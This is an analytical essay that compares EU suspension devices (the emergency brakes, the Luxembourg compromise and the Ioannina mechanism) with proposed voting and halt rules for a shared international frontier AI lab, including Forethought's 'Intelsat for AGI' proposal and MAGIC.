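# Where EU suspension devices fail as models for halting frontier AI training

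## The three EU devices and how each works

The European Union (EU) makes most of its laws by majority vote among its 27 member governments, and a law binds the governments that opposed it as well as those that supported it. Governments gave up their vetoes slowly and wanted safeguards along the way. Three of those safeguards let a minority hold up a decision that the majority is ready to take:

- an emergency brake is a treaty clause that lets one member state suspend a draft EU law and send it to the heads of government;
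- the Luxembourg compromise is a political understanding of 1966 that talks continue when a state pleads very important interests;
- the Ioannina mechanism, named after a town in Greece, obliges ministers to keep discussing a text when its opponents come close to being able to defeat it.

A shared AI lab is a proposed organisation that several governments would own and oversee, and that would train the most capable AI models. Its designers face a related problem, because the member governments would need a rule for who may order a halt to a training run (the weeks or months of computation in which a model acquires its abilities) and for what happens to the run while they disagree. The EU devices are a doubtful fit, although the EU is an obvious place to look because few groups of states have shared so much decision-making for so long. The devices act on draft laws, which take months to pass,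 while a halt in training may have to come within hours, in secret and on technical evidence. No published work appears to test the comparison at length, so much of it has to rest on inference from the legal texts and from how training works.

### How an EU law passes

Most EU laws begin as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union (the Council) must then both agree on it. In the Council, each member state has one minister who can commit its government and cast its vote. This process is called the ordinary legislative procedure.

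Disputes under the emergency brakes go to the European Council, which is a different body from the Council of the EU. It brings together the heads of state or government and does not pass laws. It normally decides by consensus, so any one leader can prevent a decision by objecting.

Protocol No 1 in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) allows a draft to come from the Commission, a group of member states, the Parliament, the Court of Justice, the European Central Bank or the European Investment Bank. Eight weeks must normally pass between the day national parliaments receive the draft and the day the Council puts it on a provisional agenda for adoption, and another ten days between that listing and the adoption of a position. The Council can shorten both periods in urgent cases if it gives its reasons.

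Once a draft reaches the ministers, the usual rule is the qualified majority. About 80% of EU legislation passes this way, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, an explanatory page last reviewed in February 2026. A Commission proposal succeeds if two conditions hold at the same time:

- at least 55% of the member states vote in favour;
- those states represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

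The first condition requires 15 of the 27 states, since 55 per cent of 27 is 14.85. Article 16 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) gives the same figures and also requires the Council to meet in public when it deliberates and votes on a draft law.

A blocking minority is a group of states large enough to prevent a qualified majority. Any 13 states can form one, whatever their populations, because only 14 others remain. A smaller group can form one if it includes at least four states and represents more than 35% of the EU's people. The four-state minimum stops three large countries from defeating a text that the other 24 support, even where those 24 represent less than 65% of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

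The voting rules change in two situations. For texts that do not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, Article 238 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) raises the required share of states to 72%, or 20 out of 27, and leaves the population condition unchanged. Eight states are then enough to block the text, whatever their population. Where the treaties require unanimity, one vote against defeats the text, but an abstention does not.

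Earlier research cited in *Exit, voice and consensus* (Öberg 2021) found that governments contested only 20–25% of legislative acts. The voting rule still matters when nobody contests an act, because a minister whom the others can outvote has a reason to settle early. Öberg contrasts bargaining in the shadow of a vote with bargaining in the shadow of a veto. Each of the three devices moves negotiations from the first towards the second, but by quite different amounts.

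### The emergency brakes

Article 48 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) contains a brake for social security, Article 82(3) for criminal procedure, and Article 83(3) for criminal offences and penalties. According to EUR-Lex's *Flexibility in EU decision-making*, an official summary, these brakes persuaded the most resistant governments to accept the ordinary legislative procedure, which uses majority voting, in fields where they had previously decided by unanimity. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, made that change.

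The criminal-law brake dates from the negotiations over the EU's failed constitutional treaty. According to Öberg, the working group that drafted the relevant provisions argued strongly for majority voting, but a number of national delegations thought the move premature and proposed the brake in 2003. He describes it as a "voice" mechanism, in the economist Albert Hirschman's sense, for governments that no longer had an "exit". They could not keep a majority decision from binding them, so they asked for a stronger say before it was made.

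**Article 48** covers laws that let people who work in another member state combine insurance periods built up in different countries and receive benefits wherever they live in the EU. EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012) sets out the following sequence.

1. A member of the Council declares that the draft would have an effect on "important aspects" of its country's social security (the system's scope, its cost and the way it raises and spends money all count) or on the system's financial balance.
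2. That member may ask for the matter to go to the European Council. The request suspends the ordinary legislative procedure.
3. The heads of government discuss the draft. They have four months, counted from the suspension.
4. They may refer the draft back to the Council, which ends the suspension, and the ministers carry on.
5. Alternatively, they may ask the Commission for a new proposal, or do nothing. In either case the original draft counts as not adopted.

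The objection has suspensive effect, which means it stops the contested act until somebody settles the objection. The procedure stops without a prior vote on the objection's merits.

The last step gives the objecting government most of its strength, because the draft falls if the European Council does not send it back within four months. A declaration that the governments attached to the Lisbon Treaty, reprinted in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), confirms that the European Council acts by consensus in this situation. The objecting government is represented there, so it can refuse to send the draft back and wait for the four months to run out. The treaty does not call this a veto, but together the two rules come very close to one.

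The same set of declarations shows why the exact form of the promise matters. EU laws on immigration from outside the Union, made under Article 79(2), can also contain social security clauses. For those clauses, the governments agreed only that a worried state's interests "will be duly taken into account". That declaration provides for neither suspension nor referral.

**Articles 82(3) and 83(3)** begin in almost the same way. Both apply to draft directives, EU laws that set a result and leave each state to write the national rules to achieve it. Article 82(3), in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), covers those that set minimum rules on matters such as the use of evidence across borders, the rights of individuals in criminal procedure and the rights of victims. Article 83(3), in the *Treaty on the functioning of the European Union* (2020),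 covers those that define crimes and penalties. Most of these concern serious cross-border crime, such as terrorism, money laundering and computer crime. Others support an EU policy in a field where the Union has already harmonised the rules.

The stated ground is narrower than in Article 48. A member of the Council must consider that the draft would affect "fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system". It may then ask for the draft to be referred to the European Council. That request suspends the procedure and starts the same four-month period.

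If the heads of government reach a consensus, they send the draft back to the Council and the suspension ends. If they disagree, at least nine states can go ahead without the rest by notifying the Parliament, the Council and the Commission within the four months. They can then use enhanced cooperation, a procedure in which a group of states adopts a law that binds only those states. Groups of states ordinarily have to obtain authorisation before using this procedure, but after a failed referral the authorisation is automatic.

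Neither clause covers a third case, where the leaders disagree and fewer than nine states want to proceed. The treaty does not lift the suspension in that case, and it does not terminate the draft as Article 48 does. Presumably the text would stay where it was until the Commission withdrew or replaced it. The official summary on EUR-Lex omits this difference and lists the same two outcomes for all three brakes: a return to the Council, or a permanent stop with a possible request for a new proposal. Only the text of Article 48 includes the second outcome.

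A government that uses the Article 48 brake can stop the law for everyone. Under the criminal-law clauses, it can keep the law from applying at home, but it cannot stop nine other member states that are determined to go ahead. The easier route for the majority also burdens the objector, which has to expect those states to set rules that its own police and courts may later have to deal with.

A government can stop the procedure without proving its ground. The treaty requires only that it "declares" or "considers" that the draft would have the effect in question. Öberg nevertheless argues that "fundamental aspects" has some content. He says a rule qualifies if it has firm support in national legislation, case law or preparatory works and serves as a key organising principle of the system. It may also qualify if EU law would damage a national legal tradition. He gives the example of Spain's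 rules on trials held in the defendant's absence, which derive from the Spanish constitution. Because the term has some content, he does not treat the brake as a veto in the strict sense, which a government can use without giving reasons and which nobody can contest. No government had used the criminal-law brake by October 2021, when he wrote.

A government can use a brake only against a draft law, not a law already in force, and existing law continues to apply during the suspension. The clauses give the European Council no power to rewrite the draft. If the draft returns to the Council, ministers can adopt it by qualified majority over the objecting government's vote. The treaty leaves open whether that government may use the brake again.

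### The Luxembourg compromise

The oldest of the three devices, the Luxembourg Compromise, came out of a French boycott. In 1965 the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the EU, had six members, and its founding treaty provided for qualified majority voting in the Council from 1 January 1966. President Charles de Gaulle of France opposed this. He also opposed plans to give the Parliament and the Commission more power over the budget. The Commission had tied those plans to the funding of the common agricultural policy, and France feared that a majority might later vote to challenge that policy. When talks on farm finance collapsed, France recalled its permanent representative on 1 July 1965 and stopped attending the Council. This "empty chair" crisis lasted about six months, until the six governments met in Luxembourg in January 1966. This account comes from *The Luxembourg Compromise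 (January 1966)*, published by CVCE, a documentation centre on the history of European integration.

The voting weights of the time help to explain the French position. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, for a total of 17. A qualified majority required 12 votes, so six were enough to block a proposal. France could therefore block one only if West Germany, Italy, Belgium or the Netherlands joined it.

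The Luxembourg Compromise of 29 January 1966 has four short points on voting. The first covers decisions that ministers may take by majority on a Commission proposal. If such a decision touches "very important interests" of at least one member state, the ministers are to try "within a reasonable time" to find a solution that all of them can adopt. A British minister quoted this passage to Parliament when an MP asked him what veto powers the compromise gave (Hansard, 1992).

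The remaining points, in Hansard (1974), record a disagreement. In the second, only the French delegation holds that discussion must continue until the ministers agree unanimously. In the third, all six delegations note that they disagree about what to do if they cannot reach complete agreement. In the fourth, they conclude that this disagreement need not prevent the Community from resuming work under the normal procedure. The ministers also listed decisions that they proposed to take by common consent.

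The six jointly accepted a duty to try, for a reasonable time, to reach a result everyone could accept. If that time ran out, France held to unanimity, while the other five held to the treaty, under which the Council could vote. People later accurately called the arrangement an "agreement to disagree". CVCE summarises the deal as a rule that negotiations must go on until everyone can accept the result, but the text supports this only as the French opinion in point two.

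The text does not define a "very important interest", say who checks a claim to one, or provide for arbitration if another government doubts the claim, so the state concerned judges for itself. It has no equivalent of a referral and sets no date on which anything lapses. Most importantly, it did not amend the Treaty of Rome. Werner wrote in his memoirs that the conference had brought France back to the table and left the treaty's legal integrity intact. At a press conference the month after the conference, de Gaulle interpreted the agreement as recognition that European economic decisions belonged to states.

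A plea under the Luxembourg compromise relies on voluntary restraint. When a minister tells the others that very important interests are at stake, the chair and the other ministers refrain from voting while talks continue, though no law requires them to. This restraint held for a long time, and governments came to use the compromise as a general right of veto, sometimes over minor issues. The restraint weakened after the other governments outvoted Britain on farm prices in 1982. The Single European Act, a treaty revision in force from July 1987, then allowed majority voting on more decisions, which CVCE says partly corrected the problem.

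### The Ioannina mechanism

The third device has a more modest aim. Ministers had disagreed over how many votes a blocking minority should need once new members joined. At Ioannina in March 1994, they agreed that if opponents fell just short of the new threshold, the Council would look for a solution that more states could support.

The present version sits in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 December 2007* (2009), numbered 2009/857/EC. Governments settled its text together with the Lisbon Treaty, and it took effect with that treaty. Since 1 April 2017 opponents of a text can use the mechanism if they represent at least 55% of either of two quantities:

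- the population needed for a blocking minority;
- the number of member states needed for a blocking minority.

A group of states can use the mechanism if it reaches 55% of either threshold for blocking a vote. Blocking by population takes more than 35% of the EU's people, and 55% of 35% is 19.25%, so a group with about 19.3% of the population qualifies. Blocking by number of states takes 13 of the 27, and 55% of 13 is 7.15, so eight states qualify.

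Suppose five member states with 20% of the EU's population oppose a Commission proposal. They cannot defeat it, because the other 22 exceed the 15 states and 65% of the population needed for a qualified majority. But they can require the Council to discuss their objections, as can eight small states with a combined 10% of the population.

Two further cases follow from the Decision's wording, though it does not state them. The Decision refers only to the first subparagraph of Article 16(4) of the Treaty on European Union, and the four-state minimum for a blocking minority is in the second. On a plain reading, two large states could therefore pass the population test by themselves. The Decision also covers texts under the 72% rule, where eight states can block. Fifty-five per cent of eight is 4.4, so five states would be enough.

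The threshold was higher from November 2014 to March 2017, when opponents had to reach three quarters of a blocking minority, or about 26.3% of the population or ten states. The Union had 28 members then, but it still took 13 to block. The threshold fell when states lost the option of asking for a vote under the older system of weighted votes.

Opponents start the mechanism by indicating that they oppose adopting the act by qualified majority. They do not have to claim a vital interest or name a threatened national system. The Council must then discuss the issue and do "all in its power" to find a satisfactory solution to their concerns. The Council's president, with the Commission's help, must take whatever initiatives are necessary to build wider agreement, and the other members must assist.

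Two phrases limit the duty. The Council has to look for its solution "within a reasonable time", a phrase that the Decision, like the Luxembourg text, does not define. The Council must also act "without prejudicing obligatory time limits laid down by Union law". In the second reading of an ordinary law, for example, the treaty gives the Council three months to approve the Parliament's amendments, extendable by one month. Ministers cannot use the Ioannina mechanism to continue discussions past that deadline.

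The mechanism suspends a vote only in a loose sense. A table of voting rules from CVCE describes the vote as "postponed" to allow discussion, but the Decision contains no such term. It requires the Council to discuss the objectors' concerns and try to address them. This naturally delays a vote, but no provision stops the legislative procedure or forbids the Council from voting after a reasonable effort. The required majority stays the same, and the objectors gain no right to have the draft changed.

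This device is weak, but the majority cannot repeal it on its own. Unlike the Luxembourg understanding, it is a binding Council decision. Protocol No 9, in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), requires the European Council to deliberate by consensus before the Council examines any draft that would amend or abolish the Decision, or indirectly change its scope or meaning through another EU act. A single government can therefore protect the duty to discuss by withholding consensus, although it normally cannot start a discussion alone.

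### The devices compared

The two kinds of emergency brake need separate columns, since they begin alike and end differently.

| | Article 48 brake | Article 82(3) and 83(3) brakes | Luxembourg compromise | Ioannina mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can trigger it** | One member state that declares an effect on important aspects, or the financial balance, of its social security system | One member state that considers fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system affected | Any member state that pleads very important interests | States with about 19.3% of the EU population, or 8 of 27 states, for a Commission proposal |
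| **Does it suspend the act?** | Yes, from the request for referral | Yes, from the request for referral | Not in law; ministers may choose to hold back from a vote | No; the Council must discuss the objections, which may delay a vote |
| **Time limit** | Four months from the suspension | Four months from the suspension | "A reasonable time" in the common text; no limit in the French view | "A reasonable time", subject to binding deadlines in EU law |
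| **Legal force** | Treaty law | Treaty law | Political understanding | Binding Council decision, which a treaty protocol protects from easy repeal |
| **If no agreement follows** | The draft counts as not adopted | Nine or more states may go ahead among themselves; if fewer want to, the treaty has no rule | In dispute since 1966: the five expected a vote, France further talks | The Council may adopt the act by qualified majority |

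## What a shared AI lab would vote on and how training is halted

The three EU devices all act on a draft law, but a "pause" at an AI lab can mean stopping the computers immediately, keeping them stopped for months, declining to start a larger training run, or withholding a finished model from its users. The member governments of a shared AI lab would need a rule for each, and the rules could differ.

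### What governments have proposed

As of December 2026, no shared AI lab exists. The nearest plan governments have announced appears to be the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December. According to the French presidency's press release, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), they intend to pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory.

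Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a plan for the seven states to form a consortium that would hold their computing capacity and own the laboratory, a non-profit company. The laboratory would hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training, for five years. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. Private partners have promised €800 million over the same period, partly in computing time and engineering help.

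EFAI is owned like a shared AI lab, but it is less clear that it would train the most capable models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a joint lab for frontier models. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports a different aim, which is to go beyond today's large language models, including work on models of the physical world and new training methods. The lab's managers, who have not yet been appointed, will choose the first programmes. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027. Paperjam's *IA* notes that each state's exact commitment is still open, and Libnanews does not report how the states would vote or who could halt a training run.

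Other governments have focused on overseeing company-owned labs. In September 2026, 22 political leaders urged the UN's members to consider creating a body that would write common standards, help check compliance and convene governments once a system's capabilities passed a set level. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the listed signatories. By late October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Such an agency would check other developers' training runs rather than decide what to do with its own.

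People in the industry also discuss a joint lab, usually calling it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, reportedly told staff that the main labs could one day merge or route their research through a single international consortium. That account is second-hand, from The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. CERN itself is developing a model with the French company Mistral, but CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* describes it as a tool for analysing particle collisions.

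### How a training run works

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. When a training run starts, the weights are close to random. The computers take a batch of text, use the model to predict each next word fragment, measure the error and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this step a great many times over weeks or months, on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

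In later stages of training, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program or operating other software. A person or an automatic checker scores each attempt, and the computers then adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model is already acting, sometimes with access to real tools, before anyone has decided to put it to use, so a halt can interrupt its actions as well as its learning.

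Chips and network links fail often at this scale, so engineers save the run at regular intervals. A saved state contains the weights and everything else needed to resume from the same point, including the run's place in the training data and a record of how each weight has recently been changing. For a model with one trillion weights, the weights alone take up two terabytes at two bytes each. A common training method also keeps a more precise copy of every weight and two running averages, at four bytes each, which brings the saved state to about 12 terabytes, small enough to fit on one large hard disk even though the chips that produced it fill a building.

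Engineers can stop a training run without destroying the model because its saved state survives. But stopping the run does not make the model safe, since anyone who can read the storage can still copy the partly trained model or load it onto other chips and use it.

Deployment means putting a trained model to use, inside the lab or outside it. The lab loads the weights onto chips and connects users or other programs to the model, which takes far fewer chips than training did. Releasing the weights is a separate step. A lab can switch off a model it offers as a service, but it cannot recall copies of the weights once outsiders have them.

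### Six decisions behind the word "pause"

One person can stop a training run. An engineer with the right permissions can end the job through the software that assigns work to the chips, preferably just after a save. Cutting the power also works, but it loses any progress since the last save. A lab's rules therefore have to settle who has access and whether technical staff may act before the governments do.

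Keeping a training run stopped is harder than stopping it, because the saved state still exists, the chips still work, and many people could restart the job. Someone has to withdraw those people's permissions at every site with a copy of the saved state, and check that nobody is running the job under another name. The lab will probably want to use the idle chips for other work, which makes the check more difficult.

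Extending a halt requires no physical act because training has already stopped, so the outcome depends on the rule that applies when nobody acts. If the halt lapses after 30 days unless members renew it, the governments that want to stay stopped have to win a vote, whereas a halt that lasts until members lift it puts that burden on the governments that want to train. The EU's Article 48 brake works the second way, since the draft law falls unless the heads of government revive it.

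Resuming training requires an intact saved state, matching software, enough suitable chips and engineers willing to do the work. If the lab has encrypted the saved state, it also needs the keys. Anyone who controls one of these can prevent a restart. The engineers may be able to continue exactly as before, go back to an earlier saved state or change the training data, so members may want to attach conditions to their approval.

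Starting the next run needs the most preparation. The lab has to find chips, electricity, data and money, so its owners will know about the run long beforehand. This makes the start of a run a natural decision gate, a planned point at which training or use may continue only after approval. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* similarly says that developers across the industry should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

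The sixth decision is whether to deploy. It can be made separately from the others, because a lab can halt training and keep using last month's saved state internally, or continue training a model that nobody is yet allowed to use. In the same statement, OpenAI reported that in September 2026 it had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Evaluation means running a model on tests, so it is physically closer to deployment than to training. An order that mentioned only training would not have stopped evaluation.

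### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

The research organisation Forethought has proposed a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), in enough detail to work through vote by vote. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. It models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the research behind the proposal as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication.

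The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would contract the technical work out to one or more AI companies. Equity, meaning ownership shares, would be divided as follows:

- the United States holds 52%;
- the other eight founders hold 15% between them;
- countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves, receive 10%, half of it in equal parts and half by population;
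- other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Votes are allocated by equity, but only countries may cast them. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The main text lists three kinds of major decision: the basic aims and values that the developers train into the AI, the release of model weights, and deployment. The draft treaty in the appendix adds the choice of contractor, the enforcement of the organisation's agreements, and amendments to the treaty.

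Neither list mentions stopping a training run, keeping it stopped, resuming it or starting the next one. Both lists are introduced with the word "include", so the members might still treat a halt as major. On a plain reading, however, a halt needs only a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. It could order a halt that all the other members opposed or refuse one that they all wanted, since they would have at most 48% of the votes.

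No EU government can pass or block a Commission proposal by itself. The EU's suspension devices protect a minority from a majority whose members change from vote to vote. In the shared lab, one country would be part of every majority and could usually form one alone.

The author intends this result for ordinary business. Forethought argues that other countries should have meaningful influence over a relatively small number of decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. That would make American participation more likely and limit bureaucracy. Many halts are ordinary business, since engineers stop runs to replace faulty chips or correct mistakes in the data, and a board of governments should not vote on those. But the proposal also presents the chance to slow down as a main reason for the project, and the author thinks that being able to pause for a few months at a time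 could be hugely valuable. A pause of that length is a strategic decision, but the voting rules treat it the same way as routine maintenance.

Suppose that tests halfway through a run show a sharp rise in the model's ability to break into computer systems. The eight other founders want to stop, but the United States does not. They lose the vote and training continues. When the run ends, any four of them can block the model's deployment by refusing to agree to it, although they could not prevent its creation. But if "deployment" covers only use outside the lab, the contractor could use the model for its own research at once.

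If countries buy the whole 23% and every share carries a vote, the founders can barely reach the two-thirds threshold on their own. The United States needs another 14.7 percentage points, and the other founders have 15. All nine founders together therefore have 67%, about a third of a point more than they need. If one of the larger founders refuses, the United States needs votes from the other countries.

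If companies buy the whole 23%, only 77 points carry votes, because company shares are non-voting. If the organisation then recalculates each member's share of the vote out of 77, the United States has 52/77, or about 67.5%, and meets the two-thirds threshold alone. Companies must own at least 22 of the 23 points for this to happen, since the American share is exactly two-thirds when 78 points carry votes.

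The project might nevertheless start in that situation. The 23% goes on sale in stages, and unsold shares presumably carry no votes. The United States would then begin with 67.5% and fall below two-thirds only as other countries bought in. Countries in good standing receive their 10% without investing, and the board of governors consists of countries with more than 1% of the investment, so that 10% might carry no votes either. In that case, the United States would have 52 of 67 percentage points, or 77.6%. The main text gives it 52% of the votes and does not explain how non-voting shares would affect the total.

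The requirement that six founders agree would then be the only real constraint on the United States, which would have to persuade five of the other eight however large its share of the votes. The draft treaty omits this requirement, so major decisions need only two-thirds of the vote share. With 67.5%, the United States could deploy a model, release its weights or amend the treaty without anyone else's vote.

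### Kill switches, keys and advance rules

The proposal also gives the other founders a way to stop the computers without winning a vote. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Every data centre would have kill switches "which leadership from all founding members have access to". The switches are meant to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it took full control of the data centres after creating AGI. The main text does not specify whether one leader may use a switch alone, and the draft treaty does not mention the switches.

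The switch's purpose rules out reading the rule as requiring all nine leaders, because the American leader could then block its use against the United States. Any number from one to eight remains possible. If one is enough, the prime minister of New Zealand could stop the most expensive training run in the world without giving a reason or calling a meeting. That is more power than the Article 48 brake gives, because a government that uses the brake must state a ground and face the other leaders. If five are needed, the switch would protect a majority of the founders but would not help a government that was alone in its concern.

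It is also unclear what would happen after a leader used the switch. Resuming needs only a simple majority, so the United States could vote to restart the run the same day, and the same leader could presumably stop it again. Repeated use of the EU's emergency brakes is similarly unclear. The switch also has a physical weakness, because officials in Berlin could use it to stop a data centre in Texas only as long as the people in Texas could not disconnect it.

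Encryption might give the founders more control over restarting a halted run. If it proves technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights, distribute the parts among the founders and allow decryption only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. This would not stop a run in progress, because in ordinary training the chips need usable weights at every step. But if the scheme also covered saved states, the United States would need five other founders to resume a halted run, even though its own votes would be enough to pass the decision. The proposal does not specify whether the scheme covers partly trained models. Engineers restart runs after routine hardware failures and could hardly ask six governments for keys each time, so the lab would probably need one procedure for faults and another for government-ordered halts.

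The table applies the main text's rules to the six decisions, assuming the United States has 52% of the votes.

| Decision | Voting rule | What the United States can do alone | Other means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop a run** | Simple majority, by default | Order it or refuse it | Kill switches, with no stated rule for their use |
| **Hold it stopped** | Simple majority, by default | Keep the hold or end it | Kill switches, if leaders may use them repeatedly |
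| **Extend the hold** | Simple majority, by default | Extend it or refuse to | None stated |
| **Resume** | Simple majority, by default | Order it or refuse it | Decryption by six founders, if saved states are encrypted |
| **Start the next run** | Simple majority, by default | Order it or refuse it | Money from new investors |
| **Deploy** | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | Refuse it | Decryption by six founders |

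Investors' control over funding could matter more as training runs grow. Under the proposal, the project would sell equity in stages to finance successive runs. The proposal's extrapolation from current trends puts the cost of the largest run at $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Investors who dislike the plans for the next run could decline to fund it, but withholding money would not give them influence over a run that is already funded.

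Under the draft treaty, members could also agree to a halt in advance. The treaty requires AI development to follow a "responsible scaling policy", a document that typically sets out which safeguards a developer must have in place before its models pass given levels of capability. Members holding two-thirds of the vote share would have to approve the policy. If it named a test result at which training must stop, no further vote would be needed at that point. Someone would still have to establish that the model had reached that result and make sure the contractor stopped training. The draft treaty classes enforcing agreements as a major decision. If this covers the project's own conduct, the United States could block enforcement with its 52% of the vote share.

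### MAGIC, an earlier proposal with a different default

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a highly secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They argued that examining a model after training is too late, because its abilities can improve rapidly during the run. The facility would therefore need constant oversight and methods to abort training at signs of dangerous capabilities. It would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and expand slowly. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building until it had new evidence.

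Training in Forethought's project continues unless a majority stops it, whereas MAGIC's developers must justify continuing, so a deadlock over safety should leave the machines off. MAGIC's single site would be easier to shut down and inspect than data centres spread over several countries, but the host state could also seize everything at once. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore wanted a neutral location, such as Singapore, while Forethought relies on dispersed data centres, kill switches and divided keys.

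The two proposals also set very different thresholds for dangerous training. MAGIC's members would prevent outside runs above a set amount of computation, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10^24 operations. The draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" requires approval only above 10^27, a thousand times as much. EFAI's public computing time would fall between the two. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a rough figure for recent hardware, 100 million hours would yield about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A single run that used the whole year's allocation would be illegal under MAGIC but would not need a vote under "Intelsat for AGI".

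## The case for letting member governments hold the brake

A shared AI lab could copy the EU's emergency brakes by letting each member government halt a training run for its own reasons, without first having to prove them. The case for this is that each government answers to its own voters for the risks they live with. Engineers can estimate the chance that a model will cause serious harm, but they cannot settle how large a chance the people of Canada or the Netherlands should have to accept. The case therefore does not depend on ministers knowing more about AI than engineers do.

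### Majorities that cannot enforce their decisions

*Not dead yet. Revisiting the 'Luxembourg Veto' and its Foundations*, a 2017 editorial in the European Constitutional Law Review, makes this argument about the EU. It argues that a lawful decision may still fail unless the institution behind it has what it calls political authority, meaning that people accept that the institution represents them, or executive authority, meaning that it can enforce the decision through the courts and ultimately the police and army. The EU has little of either. Voters still look mainly to national leaders, and the Union relies on national administrations to carry out its decisions. The Court of Justice can rule against a government that refuses, but if that government also ignores financial penalties, the Union has no further way to compel it.

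The editorial's main example is a September 2015 decision to relocate refugees from Italy and Greece, part of a scheme for 160,000 people. Hungary and Slovakia tried to take the question to the heads of government, but ministers voted anyway and outvoted Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania. Slovakia's prime minister said he would never apply the quotas, Hungary's called a referendum to back his refusal, and hardly any member state carried out the decision. Even governments that had voted for it largely failed to act, so the four states' defiance cannot fully explain the outcome. The editorial also attributes it to the failure of the "hotspots", centres for registering new arrivals.

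Charles Michel, then Belgium's prime minister, seems to have had this episode in mind in 2016 when he said that nobody can impose a decision on a leader who cannot defend it in parliament. The editorial similarly concludes that a majority wanting to keep its authority must take it into account when a state says it will not or cannot carry out a decision. On this view, the veto that grew out of the Luxembourg compromise only makes explicit a weakness that the Union would have anyway.

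The editorial discusses only the EU, so applying its argument to a shared AI lab is an inference. The argument applies best to members that the lab physically depends on. If a government hosted one of the data centres in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" proposal and lost a vote on a training run, it could cut off the electricity, and the majority could not switch it back on. The lab would do better to give that government a formal right to halt the run, with a duty to state its reasons and an agreed procedure for restarting.

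The argument is weaker for a member with nothing to withhold. If the training run takes place in Texas, a vote to continue it requires no action from New Zealand, so New Zealand's refusal to cooperate would have no effect. New Zealand's case for a brake has to rest on the fear of domination. The largest member might use the finished model to gain a lasting advantage over its partners, or accept a risk of accident that they would share.

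That fear is more reasonable in the nine-member lab than in the EU. *Not dead yet* points out that the Council has no permanent majority, so a government that outvotes another today may need its patience next year. The United States, with 52% of the lab's votes, would never need such patience from other members. Shifting majorities protect small EU countries, yet these countries still see unanimity as a potential lifeline, according to Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux*, a report on Germany's 2026 campaign against vetoes in foreign policy. Small members of the lab would have more reason to want a veto because they would lack that protection.

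### What governments accept in return for a brake

Governments accept majority voting more readily if they keep some way to stop or slow a decision. The Lisbon Treaty's brakes made majority voting acceptable in social security and criminal law, and the Ioannina mechanism came out of a similar bargain. Before Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the EU in 1995, Britain wanted to keep the number of votes needed to block a proposal at 23. Other governments insisted on raising it to 26 out of 87. Britain accepted the higher threshold in return for the mechanism, which covered opponents with 23 to 25 votes. According to the newspaper European Voice (1995), the arrangement allowed the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, an honourable retreat. Crocodile's *The new « Luxembourg compromise »* (1994) described it as a guarantee for Spain as well.

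Poland fought to revive the mechanism in 2007, during the negotiations over voting rights in what became the Lisbon Treaty. DW's *The EU Treaty* (2007) reports that Poland wanted to make it legally binding and argued that two years was a "reasonable time". The other governments agreed to a binding decision but left the period undefined. Britain and Poland both settled for less than they had asked, which suggests that governments can win over a reluctant member by offering a brake that is weaker than a veto.

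Research on voting rules helps to explain these bargains. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) summarises some of it, though the author is not a specialist, spent about 20 hours on the review and took much of the information from conversations with language models. The central trade-off comes from a 2014 article by Posner and Sykes. Requiring a larger share of votes makes decisions slower and harder to reach, but it also makes joining safer because fewer states can be bound against their will.

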